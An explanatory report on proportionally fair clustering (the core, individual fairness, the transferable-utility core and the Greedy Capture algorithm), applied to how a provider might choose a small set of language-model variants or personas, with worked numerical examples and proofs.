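# Proportionally fair clustering for choosing a small set of model variants

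## The problem: many users, a few model variants

Proportionally fair clustering is a family of methods for choosing a few representatives for a large population. Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie near one another. Centroid clustering does this by choosing k "centers" and matching every point to the nearest one. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, added a fairness condition for when the points are people. Under this condition, a group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is entitled to a center of its own if some available center would suit all its members better.

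The condition matters wherever many people must share a few things and want them in different forms. For example, the provider of a public language model can release versions that are warmer, terser or more cautious, but it must choose only a handful. In this report, a variant is any version the provider could offer, and the users are the people affected by its choice.

### What a variant can be

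Providers commonly tune a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores responses by predicting how much people will like them. The reward model learns from human judgements, typically choices between two responses to the same prompt. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The result is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that determines what action to take in each situation. Here, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

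Different reward models lead to different policies, and so do different mixtures of the same rewards. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of reward functions, for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Each setting of the weights has its own best policy, so the provider could have infinitely many policies to choose from.

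A persona is a manner of responding, such as a tone, a character, or a habit of explaining much or little. A provider can set one without training the model, by using a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation). OpenAI offers seven fixed personalities in ChatGPT: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. When asked how to spend a rainy day indoors, the Efficient one gives a bare list of chores and hobbies, while the Cynical one suggests using the weather as an excuse to avoid people. For Claude Code, a programming assistant, Anthropic's *Output styles* page lists a default and four alternatives: Proactive, Concise, Explanatory and Learning. Each alternative adds its own instructions to the standard ones. Under Learning, for instance, Claude leaves a few lines of code for the user to write.

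### Why a handful, and not one or a million

One variant is too few because users want different things from a model. When OpenAI expanded its set of personalities in November 2025, Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT, and that some wanted blunt, neutral responses while others wanted empathy and conversation. Simo conceded that the eight personalities then available did not cover human diversity either, but reported that many people prefer a simple, guided choice to a long list of settings.

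At the other extreme, each user could have their own variant. For tone, this is already an alternative to a fixed menu, since both companies let users write their own instructions. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of three default styles from the Claude app and suggests that users describe the behavior they want in their own words.

Keeping many variants is expensive when each one needs training. Kim and colleagues list the costs of training, storing, and serving each fine-tuned policy, and of evaluating it through human review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Personal variants also require preference data from every user, which can be noisy or go out of date. Users can't reliably get the behavior they want by setting the weights on each objective themselves. Someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness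 might set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a policy that behaves differently from what they had in mind.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly linearly with the number of models served. The company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception to keep it available to paying subscribers. The linear estimate applies to whole models. A persona defined by a paragraph of instructions costs far less to serve, so the case for a small k has to rest mainly on the effort of testing each persona.

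Researchers disagree about how much testing a change of style requires. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five language models on conversations with responses rewritten to sound warmer. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a provider who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these models remained about as accurate as the originals.

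Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the losses to the training data instead. They fine-tuned models on a larger set of such conversations without rewriting the responses, and found losses about as large as with warm rewriting, or larger. One Llama model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the unchanged responses, while the version trained on warm responses scored 0.41. The two controls support different explanations, and the cause remains unsettled. On either explanation, retraining a model for style can reduce its accuracy, and a provider can detect this only by testing that particular variant.

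Even a change of prompt can have this effect. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to be warm in all contexts, its score on a trivia test dropped from 0.732 to 0.620. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics gave the best trivia score of all the prompts they tried. OpenAI states that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates and not what it can do. These results do not refute that statement, which concerns other prompts and newer models, but they do mean that it needs to be tested.

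Variants can also interfere with one another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with Nerdy, a ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt and its own reward signal in training. The signal happened to favor metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to responses outside that persona. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, dropped the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then the next model was already in training, and it also tended to mention goblins. The harm was slight, but it reached users who had never chosen Nerdy, and finding the cause took an investigation.

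More variants can also mean a little more legal work. According to the National Law Review, California requires developers to publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That rule might cover a heavily retrained variant, but probably not one that only has a new system prompt.

Providers also have a reason unrelated to cost to limit personalization. Simo warns that extreme personalization could reinforce a user's worldview and tell people only what they want to hear. A provider that chooses among a few tested variants keeps some control over that risk.

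### Users and variants as points in a space

Suppose, then, that the provider has settled on a number k. The formal setting, in the notation of Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, has four ingredients: n users, a candidate set C of variants that the provider could offer, the number k, and a distance d. For a user i and a variant c, the distance d(i, c) measures how badly c suits i. (How to obtain such a number is a hard question in its own right, since nobody can run a tape measure from a person to a reward model.) The provider picks a selection X of k variants from C, and each user goes to the nearest one. A user's loss is the distance to it:

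loss(i, X) = the smallest d(i, c) over all c in X.

This definition assumes that a user's loss depends only on the nearest selected variant. It also assumes that any number of users can share a variant without making it worse for each other, so the variants behave like public goods.

The distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality: d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(c, b) for any three points, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If Ana and Ben are both close to variant x, and Ben is also close to variant y, then Ana cannot be very far from y, because the route from Ana to x to Ben to y consists of three short steps. The provider can therefore learn something about the other members of a group from what suits one of them.

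The setting is the same as in facility location, where a city decides where to put k schools, hospitals or parks and residents want one nearby. Cookson and colleagues give a second example, closer to language models, in which a moderator has time for k of the questions an audience has submitted. People whose question is left out would at least like to hear one with a similar meaning.

The classical objectives each boil a selection down to one number, which the provider then tries to make as small as possible:

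- k-means adds up the squares of all users' losses.
- k-median adds up the losses themselves.
- k-center looks only at the largest loss of any user.

(The familiar k-means procedure in statistics software may put a center anywhere in the space. Here the centers must come from C.)

### Twelve users on a line

A small example shows how these objectives can affect large groups. Suppose users and variants are points on a line, and distance is the absolute difference between their positions. Two users are at 0, two at 20, four at 100 and four at 104. The provider may offer three of the six candidate variants, which are at 0, 10, 20, 100, 102 and 104.

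With twelve users and three variants, there are four users per variant. The users form three groups of four: a scattered group at 0 and 20, a group at 100, and a group at 104. Selecting {10, 100, 104} gives each group its own variant. The scattered users then each have a loss of 10, and everyone else has no loss. Selecting {0, 20, 102} instead gives the scattered users no loss, while the other eight share the variant at 102 and each have a loss of 2.

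| Objective | {0, 20, 102} | {10, 100, 104} |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 8 × 2² = 32 | 4 × 10² = 400 |
| k-median | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| k-center | 2 | 10 |

No other selection from the candidates beats {0, 20, 102} on any of the three objectives, though {0, 20, 100} and {0, 20, 104} tie with it on k-median, also with a value of 16. So the eight users in two groups of four share one variant, while the remaining four users get two.

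Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern with parks. Two dense town centers lie close together and a sprawling suburb lies far away, each with a third of the residents. The city can build three parks. Minimizing the k-means or k-median objective puts two of them in the suburb and leaves the town centers to share the third, because distances within the suburb are longer.

Group size only weakly offsets distance. If the four scattered users stay where they are and there are 49 users at each of 100 and 104, the k-means cost of making those 98 users share variant 102 is 98 × 4 = 392, which is still below 400. The 98 users therefore share one variant, while the four scattered users get two. Under k-median, the larger group gets a second variant once each place holds more than ten users. Under k-center it never does, because the largest loss stays at 2 no matter how many users share the variant.

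Whether this is unfair depends on what one thinks the users are owed. {0, 20, 102} is the better choice for reducing overall dissatisfaction or sparing anyone a very bad fit, because it has the lower total loss and its worst-off user does better than the worst-off user under {10, 100, 104}. The argument against it is that the four users at 100 are entitled to a variant that suits them. They are a third of the population, and one variant would suit them all exactly, but the provider has passed it over to give a second variant to a group of the same size. Under proportional fairness, their complaint is justified. The core, the solution concept from economics on which Chen and colleagues modelled their definition, expresses that complaint as a precise condition.

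The entitlement view also has the practical advantage that it doesn't require comparing one user's distance with another's. Minimising a sum or maximum does require this, so variants end up closer to groups whose distances are large. The complaint of the four users at 100 depends only on each of them being nearer to variant 100 than to variant 102.

### A different aim from demographic balance

"Fair clustering" has another meaning in machine learning. In the version Chen and colleagues contrast with their own, each point is colored red or blue to show its demographic group. A clustering is balanced if every cluster has roughly the same ratio of red to blue as the whole population. The purpose is to keep cluster membership from revealing a person's color, so that later predictions based on the clusters cannot discriminate by it.

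The twelve users show that a selection can be balanced or proportional without being both. If half of the users at each position are red and half are blue, the selection {0, 20, 102} produces clusters of two, two and eight users, each evenly mixed. This clustering is perfectly balanced, but eight users share one variant. If instead the four users at 100 are red and all the others are blue, the selection {10, 100, 104} produces one entirely red cluster and two entirely blue ones. This clustering is as unbalanced as possible, although each group of four has its own variant.

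Balance constrains which users are grouped together, while proportional fairness concerns how well a variant fits the people who use it. Proportional fairness needs no list of protected groups because it covers every group that is large enough. This helps a provider that does not know its users' race, sex or religion, or whose users' wishes cut across such lines. A large protected group whose members want similar things has the same claim as any other group, even if the provider never identified it. A protected group has no claim of its own if it is too small, however badly the chosen variants serve it, or if its members want such different things that no single variant would be an improvement for enough of them.

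## The core: when a group can demand its own variant

The four users at 100 object to {0, 20, 102} because there are enough of them to merit one variant, and variant 100 would suit each of them better than the one they share. Chen and colleagues call such a group a blocking coalition. A set S of users is a blocking coalition against a selection X if it meets the quota and there is a candidate y with

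d(i, y) < loss(i, X) for every user i in S.

The core is the set of selections with no blocking coalition. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where an outcome is in the core if no group of players could do better by leaving and acting on its own.

Researchers use two quotas for the minimum group size. Under the Hare quota, a group needs at least n/k members, which is the size of each part when the population splits into k equal parts. Under the Droop quota, it needs more than n/(k+1) members. This is the lowest threshold that k + 1 separate groups cannot all meet, since together they would have more than n members. With twelve users and three variants, both quotas are four users. With 1,200 users, the Hare quota is 400 and the Droop quota is 301. Any group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota, so the Droop core is the stricter condition on a selection.

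The choice of quota matters most when there is only one variant. As Cookson and colleagues point out, a coalition under the Hare quota must then include every user, so a single user who likes the chosen variant best can block a complaint from everyone else. Under the Droop quota, a coalition needs only a strict majority.

In the running example, two coalitions block {0, 20, 102}. The four users at 100 want variant 100, and the four at 104 want variant 104. No coalition blocks {10, 100, 104}. The eight users at 100 and 104 already have zero loss, so a blocking coalition would need all four scattered users, and each of them would have to be less than 10 away from the new variant. Variant 0 is nearer than variant 10 for two of them but farther for the other two, while variant 20 is farther for the first two and nearer for the others.

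The selections {0, 100, 104} and {20, 100, 104} are also in the core. Each leaves two users with a loss of 20, but two users are fewer than the quota requires. The core does not rank these three selections.

The α-core is a weaker condition, in which small improvements don't count. A group now blocks only if every member's distance would shrink by more than a factor α:

α · d(i, y) < loss(i, X) for every user i in S.

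Setting α = 1 gives the core. The selection {0, 20, 102} is not in the α-core for any α, because the users at 100 could cut their loss from 2 to 0. If the candidates at 100 and 104 were at 99.5 and 104.5 instead, these users could cut their loss only to 0.5. The selection would then be in the 4-core, but not in the α-core for any smaller α.

### Why one variant at a time is enough

Chen and colleagues start from a broader entitlement that lets r quotas of users choose r variants, so a group of two quotas could demand two variants at once. They show that this adds nothing to the right of one quota to demand one variant.

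Suppose r quotas of users would all be better off with some set Y of r variants. If we group these users by their nearest variant in Y, there are at most r groups, so at least one contains a full quota. Everyone in that group gains from the same variant, so the group is already a blocking coalition. In the example, the eight users at 100 and 104 could jointly demand {100, 104}, but the four at 100 can block without the others. The argument assumes that users care only about their nearest variant, and it fails if they also benefit from the second or third nearest.

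### How the core can be empty

Some instances have no core selection at all. In one that Chen and colleagues give, there are six users, six candidates and three variants to choose, so two users meet the quota. The users form two halves, so far apart that a variant in one half is useless to the other. These are the distances in the first half, and the second half is an exact copy:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
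|---|---|---|---|
| User a₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| User a₂ | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| User a₃ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Three variants are shared between two halves, so one half gets at most one. Suppose it gets x₁. Users a₁ and a₂ would then both halve their distance by moving to x₃, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1, so they block. If the provider replaces x₁ with x₃, users a₁ and a₃ can halve their distances by moving to x₂. If it then switches to x₂, users a₂ and a₃ can halve theirs by moving back to x₁. Since the blocking users halve their distances at every step, the α-core is empty for every α below 2.

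This is the majority cycle of voting theory. Two of the three users prefer x₁ to x₂, two prefer x₂ to x₃, and two prefer x₃ to x₁, so whichever variant wins, a majority prefers a different one. Aziz, Elkind and colleagues study the same condition for elections in which voters only rank the candidates, in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017). They call a committee locally stable if no group of voters that meets the quota prefers the same outside candidate to every committee member. With one seat, the Droop quota and an odd number of voters, the only stable choice is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Aziz and colleagues also combine several cycles into an election with no stable committee.

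With a single variant and the Droop quota, the core can be empty only if majority preferences form a cycle. Cookson and colleagues draw an arrow from one candidate to another whenever a strict majority would make that move. If the core is empty, every candidate has an arrow leading away from it, so following the arrows eventually leads back to a candidate already visited.

Under the Hare quota, the three users in the table could not do this alone, because with k = 1 they would have to be unanimous. The instance therefore needs its second half. Each half has half the population, so its fair share is one and a half variants, but a variant cannot be divided. The difficulty disappears when shares can be divided. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) recounts a 1970 theorem by the economist Duncan Foley about dividing a budget among public projects. Under standard assumptions, there is always an allocation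 that no coalition could improve on for all its members by spending its proportional share of the budget.

A solution always exists when α is large enough. Chen and colleagues proved that 1 + √2, about 2.41, is enough. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that 2 is enough when every user's own position is a candidate.

### What a core selection guarantees

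Every core selection is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other selection of k variants would be better for every user. If a better one existed, at least one of its k variants would serve at least n/k of the n users, and those users would form a blocking coalition.

The guarantee is weak. Suppose five users are at 100, five at 104 and two at 0, and the provider selects {100, 102, 104}. Replacing variant 102 with variant 0 would help two users and hurt no one. The selection is still in the core, because a group needs at least four users to demand its own variant. A provider therefore needs another criterion to choose among selections in the core.

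Chen and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the definition doesn't refer to protected groups and is scale invariant, meaning that multiplying all distances by the same number has no effect. The exact core uses only the order in which each user ranks the variants, which is why Aziz and colleagues could define it for ranked ballots. The α-core, however, requires ratios of distances.

Another advantage they list is robustness to outliers, which is not always desirable. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2019) gives an example with one user at −x, two at 0, two at 1 and one at x, and three variants to place at users' positions. When x is large, k-means, k-median and k-center all put variants at −x and x, so the four users in the middle share one. Any core selection must include 0 and 1, because two users meet the quota. At least one of the outer users then has a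 loss of about x, however large x is. That is welcome if the outer points are faulty data, but if they are people with unusual needs, the core gives them no guarantee.

### Individual fairness: a guarantee for each user

Jung and colleagues propose a different condition, one that gives every user a claim, however isolated. Each variant serves n/k users on average, so a user might reasonably hope for a variant no farther away than the n/k-th nearest user, counting themselves as the first. Jung and colleagues call this distance the neighborhood radius, written here as r(i). A selection is β-individually fair if

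loss(i, X) ≤ β · r(i) for every user i.

Jung and colleagues' motivating case is where to build hospitals. People in a city can expect one within a mile, while people in the countryside cannot, and the radius adjusts for this. The condition makes sense only if every user's position is a candidate, because otherwise a remote group might have no candidate near it. They show that β = 2 is always attainable, and that in some instances no smaller β is.

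The two notions agree on the running example. The users at 100 have a radius of 0 because four of them share that position, but {0, 20, 102} leaves them with a loss of 2. The scattered users have a radius of 20, and {10, 100, 104} leaves them with a loss of half that.

Individual fairness and the core can give different results when a user's neighbors are already content. Suppose six users are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the candidates are those positions, and the selection is {0, 4}. Three users meet the quota. The user at 2 has a radius of 1, because there is a neighbor at distance 1 on each side, but the nearest variant is 2 away. This user has a valid complaint under individual fairness but not under the core, because the users at 1 and 3 already have a variant at distance 1 and would gain nothing from one at 2.

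*Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2023) gives an example of the opposite. Four users are all 2 apart, and the provider can offer only one variant. Variant w is 2 away from every user, and variant c is 1 away. Each user's radius is 2, so w is individually fair even though all four users are twice as close to c. Individual fairness therefore doesn't guarantee even weak Pareto optimality.

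### The transferable-utility core: comparing totals

Li, Li and colleagues, in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, keep the group claim but change what counts as an improvement. In their version, a group that meets the quota blocks if its total distance would fall, even if some members end up worse off:

sum of d(i, y) over S < sum of loss(i, X) over S.

The transferable-utility core is intended for groups whose members can pay one another, so that those who gain can compensate those who lose. In the paper's example, a government builds 11 parks for a city of 10,000 people and ten suburbs of 100 people each. The quota is 1,000, the suburbs' combined population. Under the ordinary core, the suburbs are entitled to one park, which can be in any of them. The 100 residents of the suburb that gets it would lose if it moved, and the other 900 are too few to block. The transferable-utility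 core requires the site with the lowest total distance for all 1,000.

This stronger condition is much harder to meet. Suppose there are four users, each at their own candidate position and all at distance 1 from one another, and two variants to choose. Whichever two positions are chosen, the two users left out have a total distance of 2. Making one of their positions a variant would reduce that total to 1, so every selection has a blocking coalition. These two users would not block under the ordinary core, because only one of them would gain.

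Allowing a constant factor of slack does not help either, even on a line. Following the construction by Li and colleagues, suppose 101 positions lie one unit apart, with 100 users at each, and the provider can place 100 variants anywhere on the line. The quota is 101. At least one position has no variant less than half a unit away, so the total distance from its 100 users to their nearest variants is at least 50. They can reach the quota by adding one user from the next position. A new variant at their own position would reduce the group's total distance to 1, an improvement by a factor of at least 50. This factor grows without limit as the numbers of positions, users per position and variants grow together.

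Li and colleagues therefore also relax the requirement on group size. A selection is in the (γ, δ)-transferable core if no group of at least γ · n/k users could cut its total distance by more than a factor of δ.

### How far one notion guarantees another

Researchers had treated these conditions as separate until Kellerhals and Peters worked out how much each one implies about the others.

| A selection with | also has | if |
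|---|---|---|
| α-core | (1 + α)-individual fairness | every user's position is a candidate |
| β-individual fairness | 2β-core | every user's position is a candidate |
| β-individual fairness | (1 + β)-core | the candidates are exactly the users' positions |
| α-core | (γ, γ(α + 1)/(γ − 1))-transferable core | γ > 1 |
| (1, α)-transferable core | α-core | always |

A selection in the α-core also satisfies a bound on individual fairness. The n/k users nearest to any user j, including j, cannot block such a selection with j's own position as the new variant, so some member i of this group has a loss of at most α · d(i, j). By the triangle inequality, the distance from j to i's variant is at most (1 + α) · d(i, j), which is at most (1 + α) · r(j).

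In the other direction, take any group that meets the quota and any candidate c, and let i be the member farthest from c. By the triangle inequality, the whole group lies within 2 · d(i, c) of i, so r(i) is at most 2 · d(i, c). Individual fairness then limits i's loss to 2β · d(i, c), so moving to c would reduce i's loss by at most a factor of 2β.

Kellerhals and Peters show that none of the three constants linking the core with individual fairness can be improved. The two examples above reach the limit for α = 1 and β = 1, because the user at 2 has a loss of twice the radius and the four users offered w could halve their distance.

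The bound on how much a group can reduce its total distance depends on the group's size. If a selection is in the exact core, a group of twice the quota can cut its total distance by at most a factor of 4, and Kellerhals and Peters give instances where the factor comes arbitrarily close to 3. As the group's size shrinks toward the quota (γ approaches 1), the bound becomes infinite, which is consistent with the example of the 101 positions. A provider that meets one of these conditions therefore also meets the others to a fair degree, but this does not guarantee protection for the total distance of groups that only just meet the quota.

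### Why size should create a claim

The moral case for the core rests on four premises:

1. Every user has an equal share in the k variants, namely k/n of a variant.
2. Users may pool their shares, and a pool worth one whole variant may choose one.
3. A pool may include only users who gain from its choice.
4. A selection that denies such a pool its choice is unfair.

*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) defends the equal share for public money. In participatory budgeting, residents decide how a city spends part of its budget, and in the core, each group controls a fraction of the money equal to its fraction of the residents. Suppose a bare majority wants one project and everyone else wants another. If the city funds projects in order of votes, the majority's project gets all the money. If instead all residents but one want the same project, a rule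 that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off person gives half the money to the remaining resident's project. In both cases, the core divides the money in proportion to the number of supporters.

It is natural to say that each resident owns a share of tax money. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) describes the core as a form of fair taxation under which no group would do better by leaving with its share of the common resources. The paper also mentions federated learning, where several parties train one model together using their own data and computers. If some of them could train a better model for themselves with what they contribute, they would have good reason to quit.

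Users of a commercial model cannot leave and take a third of its variants with them. The company paid for the variants, and some users pay more than others. The equal share therefore has to rest on the moral idea that each user counts equally, which is more persuasive for a publicly funded model than for a product that people can decline to buy.

One can also accept that everyone counts equally and still doubt that group size should decide who gets a variant. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract for a talk on value alignment, builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A user who needs a plainly worded variant to understand medical advice seems to have a stronger claim than one who would enjoy more jokes, yet the core gives them equal weight. The mathematics would allow unequal weights, since Cookson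 and colleagues already weight each position by the share of the population there. But someone would have to judge whose need is greater, and part of the core's appeal was that it avoided such judgments.

### Why every member must gain

If a group's claim consists of its members' pooled shares, then using the share of a member who would lose means taking that share without consent. This is the best reason to require that every member gain. The rule is also less restrictive than it looks, because a group can leave out its unwilling members and still block if the rest meet the quota.

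In the suburbs example they are too few, and 100 people prevent an improvement for 900. Li and colleagues object that the ordinary core leaves out side payments, which would let the 900 compensate the 100. Such payments are plausible among neighbors who share the cost of driving to a park, but less so among users of a language model, who mostly don't know one another and have no way to pay. Without payments, a lower total doesn't compensate those who lose.

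Using totals also means comparing one user's distances with another's, which the ordinary core and the α-core avoid. If a user's estimated distances were all twice as large, that user would count twice as much.

### Harmful variants and the candidate set

Suppose a third of the users would be best served by a variant that helps them harass people. If this variant is in the candidate set, the core requires the provider to offer it, or another variant that suits at least one of these users at least as well. Otherwise, they form a blocking coalition. The definition doesn't account for harm to the people they harass, because d(i, c) measures only how badly variant c suits user i.

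Counting the victims among the users wouldn't solve the problem. A user's loss is the distance to the nearest chosen variant, so adding a variant can lower someone's loss but never raise it. The model therefore can't represent the harm that one person's variant does to another person. The victims could claim a variant that suits them but could not object to the harmful one.

The provider therefore has to exclude harmful behavior before the selection begins. Chen and colleagues let a group demand only "feasible" centers, so no group can demand a variant outside the candidate set C. The provider could use safety tests to decide which variants enter C, then apply proportional fairness to those.

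The same step can also remove legitimate claims. If the provider in the running example drops variants 100 and 104 from C, then {0, 20, 102} is in the core because the eight users who share variant 102 have no better candidate, even though their losses have not changed. Being in the core therefore means little unless C was chosen for good reasons, which have to come from outside the definition of the core.

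There is also no obvious neutral way to draw up the list of candidates. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) discusses this difficulty for AI alignment in general. An election has a list of candidates, but the options for a language model could be every possible setting of its parameters, which nobody could meaningfully compare. Developers usually ask people to choose between a few responses to one prompt instead, which doesn't settle how the model should behave on other prompts.

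### Complaints as a reason to build separate systems

Conitzer and colleagues also consider when one AI system should become several. They compare this to a group choosing a restaurant, where it can make sense to split up if people disagree strongly. Developers could fix the groups in advance, for example by country, or form them from feedback. Conitzer and colleagues also describe a group that feels badly served by an existing system and pools its resources to build its own, and they refer to cooperative game theory for analyzing such cases. Berker and colleagues read this as a proposal that "core-like deviations" can guide the decision to create multiple systems.

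In the core, k is fixed, so satisfying the four users at 100 means taking a variant away from somebody else. Under the proposal, a group that builds its own system takes nothing from the others. Whether it can do so depends on what the system costs and what the members can contribute, so the group size required may be far from n/k. A provider could still use blocking coalitions to judge whether k is too small. If every possible selection of k variants has a blocking coalition, as in the six-user example, that suggests k is too small. If some other selection has none, that suggests only that the provider chose badly.

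Conitzer and colleagues are cautious about acting on such signals. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and sometimes a split is not feasible, as when a national government wants a single system for all its citizens. Systems built for different groups may also have to deal with one another, and could come into conflict if their goals differ. Conitzer and colleagues suggest it might be best to avoid having multiple AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. This concern is minor for variants that differ only in tone but much more serious for policies that act on their users' behalf.

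## Greedy Capture: an algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee

Some instances have no core selection, so a provider needs a method that always comes close to one. Chen and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Greedy Capture, that always finds a selection in the (1 + √2)-core.

The algorithm grows a ball around each candidate. At radius δ, the ball contains every user within distance δ of that candidate.

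1. All balls start at radius 0, and all users start out uncaptured.
2. The balls grow at the same speed.
3. When the ball around an unopened candidate contains at least n/k uncaptured users, the algorithm opens that candidate, and its ball captures them.
4. The balls around opened candidates keep growing and capture any uncaptured users they reach.
5. When no uncaptured users remain, the algorithm stops and returns the opened candidates.

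If several balls fill at the same radius, the algorithm opens them one at a time, counting only users who are still uncaptured. It opens at most k variants, because each opening captures at least n/k new users. At the end, the algorithm assigns each user to the nearest opened variant, which may not be the one that captured them.

In the running example, the quota is four. At radius 0, the balls at 100 and 104 each contain four users, so both candidates open. At radius 2, the ball at 102 contains all eight of these users, but they no longer count. At radius 10, the ball at 10 contains the two users at 0 and the two at 20, so the candidate at 10 opens and the algorithm stops. The result is {10, 100, 104}, which is in the core.

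### Why no group can gain by more than 1 + √2

Suppose Greedy Capture returns a selection X, and a group S that meets the quota would prefer an unchosen candidate y. A member's improvement factor is their current loss divided by their distance to y. The proof shows that at least one member of S has an improvement factor of at most 1 + √2.

Let r be the largest distance from y to any member of S. At radius r, the ball around y contains all of S. If no member had been captured by then, y would have opened. Since y never opened, the ball around some chosen variant x must have captured a member i by then, so d(i, x) ≤ r.

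This limits the improvement of user i, whose loss is at most r:

improvement of i ≤ r / d(i, y) = z.

Now take the member j who is farthest from y, so that d(j, y) = r. One route from j to x goes through y and then i. By the triangle inequality, j's loss is at most the length of this route:

loss(j, X) ≤ d(j, y) + d(y, i) + d(i, x) ≤ r + d(i, y) + r.

Dividing by r gives

improvement of j ≤ 2 + d(i, y)/r = 2 + 1/z.

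If y is close to i, then z is large and i may gain a lot, but j's bound is then close to 2. If y is farther from i, j's bound is looser, but i gains less. The smaller of the two bounds is largest when they are equal:

z = 2 + 1/z, so z² − 2z − 1 = 0, so z = 1 + √2.

At least one of the two users therefore improves by a factor of at most 1 + √2. (If i is exactly at y, the first bound is infinite, but the second is 2. If r = 0, user i already has no loss and can't gain.)

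The proof assumes nothing about distances beyond the triangle inequality. Kellerhals and Peters (2025) point out in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* that the proof also works for smaller quotas, as long as the algorithm still opens at most k variants. The Droop quota meets this condition, so a provider can use it in Greedy Capture and get the same factor.

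The proof does not use step 4. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, confirm that the bound still holds if opened balls stop growing, provided that users can still switch to their nearest variant at the end. Step 4 is useful because it saves places. Suppose four users are at 0, four at 100, two at 101 and two at 108, and the three candidates are at 0, 100 and 104.5. Variants 0 and 100 open immediately. At radius 1, the ball at 100 captures the users at 101, so variant 104.5 stays closed and the provider has a place left to fill. Without that capture, variant 104.5 would open at radius 3.5 for the users at 101 and 108, although those at 101 are already closer to variant 100.

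### An instance that reaches the bound

Chen and colleagues give an instance in which Greedy Capture does as badly as the proof allows. They list the distances in a table, but each half of the instance can also be placed on a line. In one half, three users are at −1, 0.414 (√2 − 1) and 2.414 (√2 + 1), and two candidates are at 0 and 1.414 (√2). The other half is an identical copy far away. The provider may choose three variants for the six users, so the quota is two users.

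Each candidate's ball reaches two users at radius 1. If the second and third users are slightly closer to the candidate at 1.414, that candidate opens first and captures both of them. The user at −1 can't open the candidate at 0 alone, so the ball at 1.414 eventually captures this user too. But the users at −1 and 0.414 would both prefer the variant at 0. The first would cut their distance from 2.414 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0.414, both improvements by a factor of about 2.414.

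The algorithm makes the same choice in the other half, so it opens only two variants. Using the third place would fix one half but not the other. Opening the candidate at 0 in each half gives a selection in the core, because only the third user in each half would want to move. Greedy Capture can therefore return a selection outside the core even when the core isn't empty. Its factor is not far from the best possible, since Cookson and colleagues found an instance in which every selection leaves some group able to improve by a factor of 2.1508.

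### Running time

With m candidates, Greedy Capture takes roughly m · n steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It has to process the distance between every user and every candidate, from shortest to longest.

A provider with hundreds of millions of users can run the algorithm on a random sample instead. Chen and colleagues show that a sample of k³/ε² users is enough, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor that depends on m. With high probability, the factor of 1 + √2 holds in the whole population for every group that exceeds the quota by a fraction ε. For five variants and ε = 0.1, k³/ε² is 12,500. The required sample doesn't grow with the population, so the provider needs distances for only a small fraction of its users.

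### A factor of 2 for Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance in any number of dimensions. *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) proves that Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 under this distance if every point of the space is a candidate.

Their proof looks at where a blocking coalition can be. If all its members would improve by a factor of more than ρ by moving from x to y, they all lie in the region where points are at least ρ times closer to y than to x. In Euclidean space this region is a ball, a fact known to the Greek geometer Apollonius. Its radius is

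ρ/(ρ² − 1) · d(x, y).

The center of this ball is slightly beyond y. On a line with x at 0 and y at 3, for example, the points at least twice as close to y as to x run from 2 to 6. They fit in a ball of radius 2 around 4, while a ball around y would need a radius of 3. When every point is a candidate, Greedy Capture also grows a ball around 4, so it finds the group sooner.

Suppose x captured the first member i of the coalition. Then d(i, x) can be at most the radius of that region, or the algorithm would have opened a variant at its center first. Also, d(i, y) is less than d(i, x)/ρ, because i improves by more than ρ. Putting these into the triangle inequality gives

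d(x, y) ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) < (1 + 1/ρ) · ρ/(ρ² − 1) · d(x, y) = d(x, y)/(ρ − 1).

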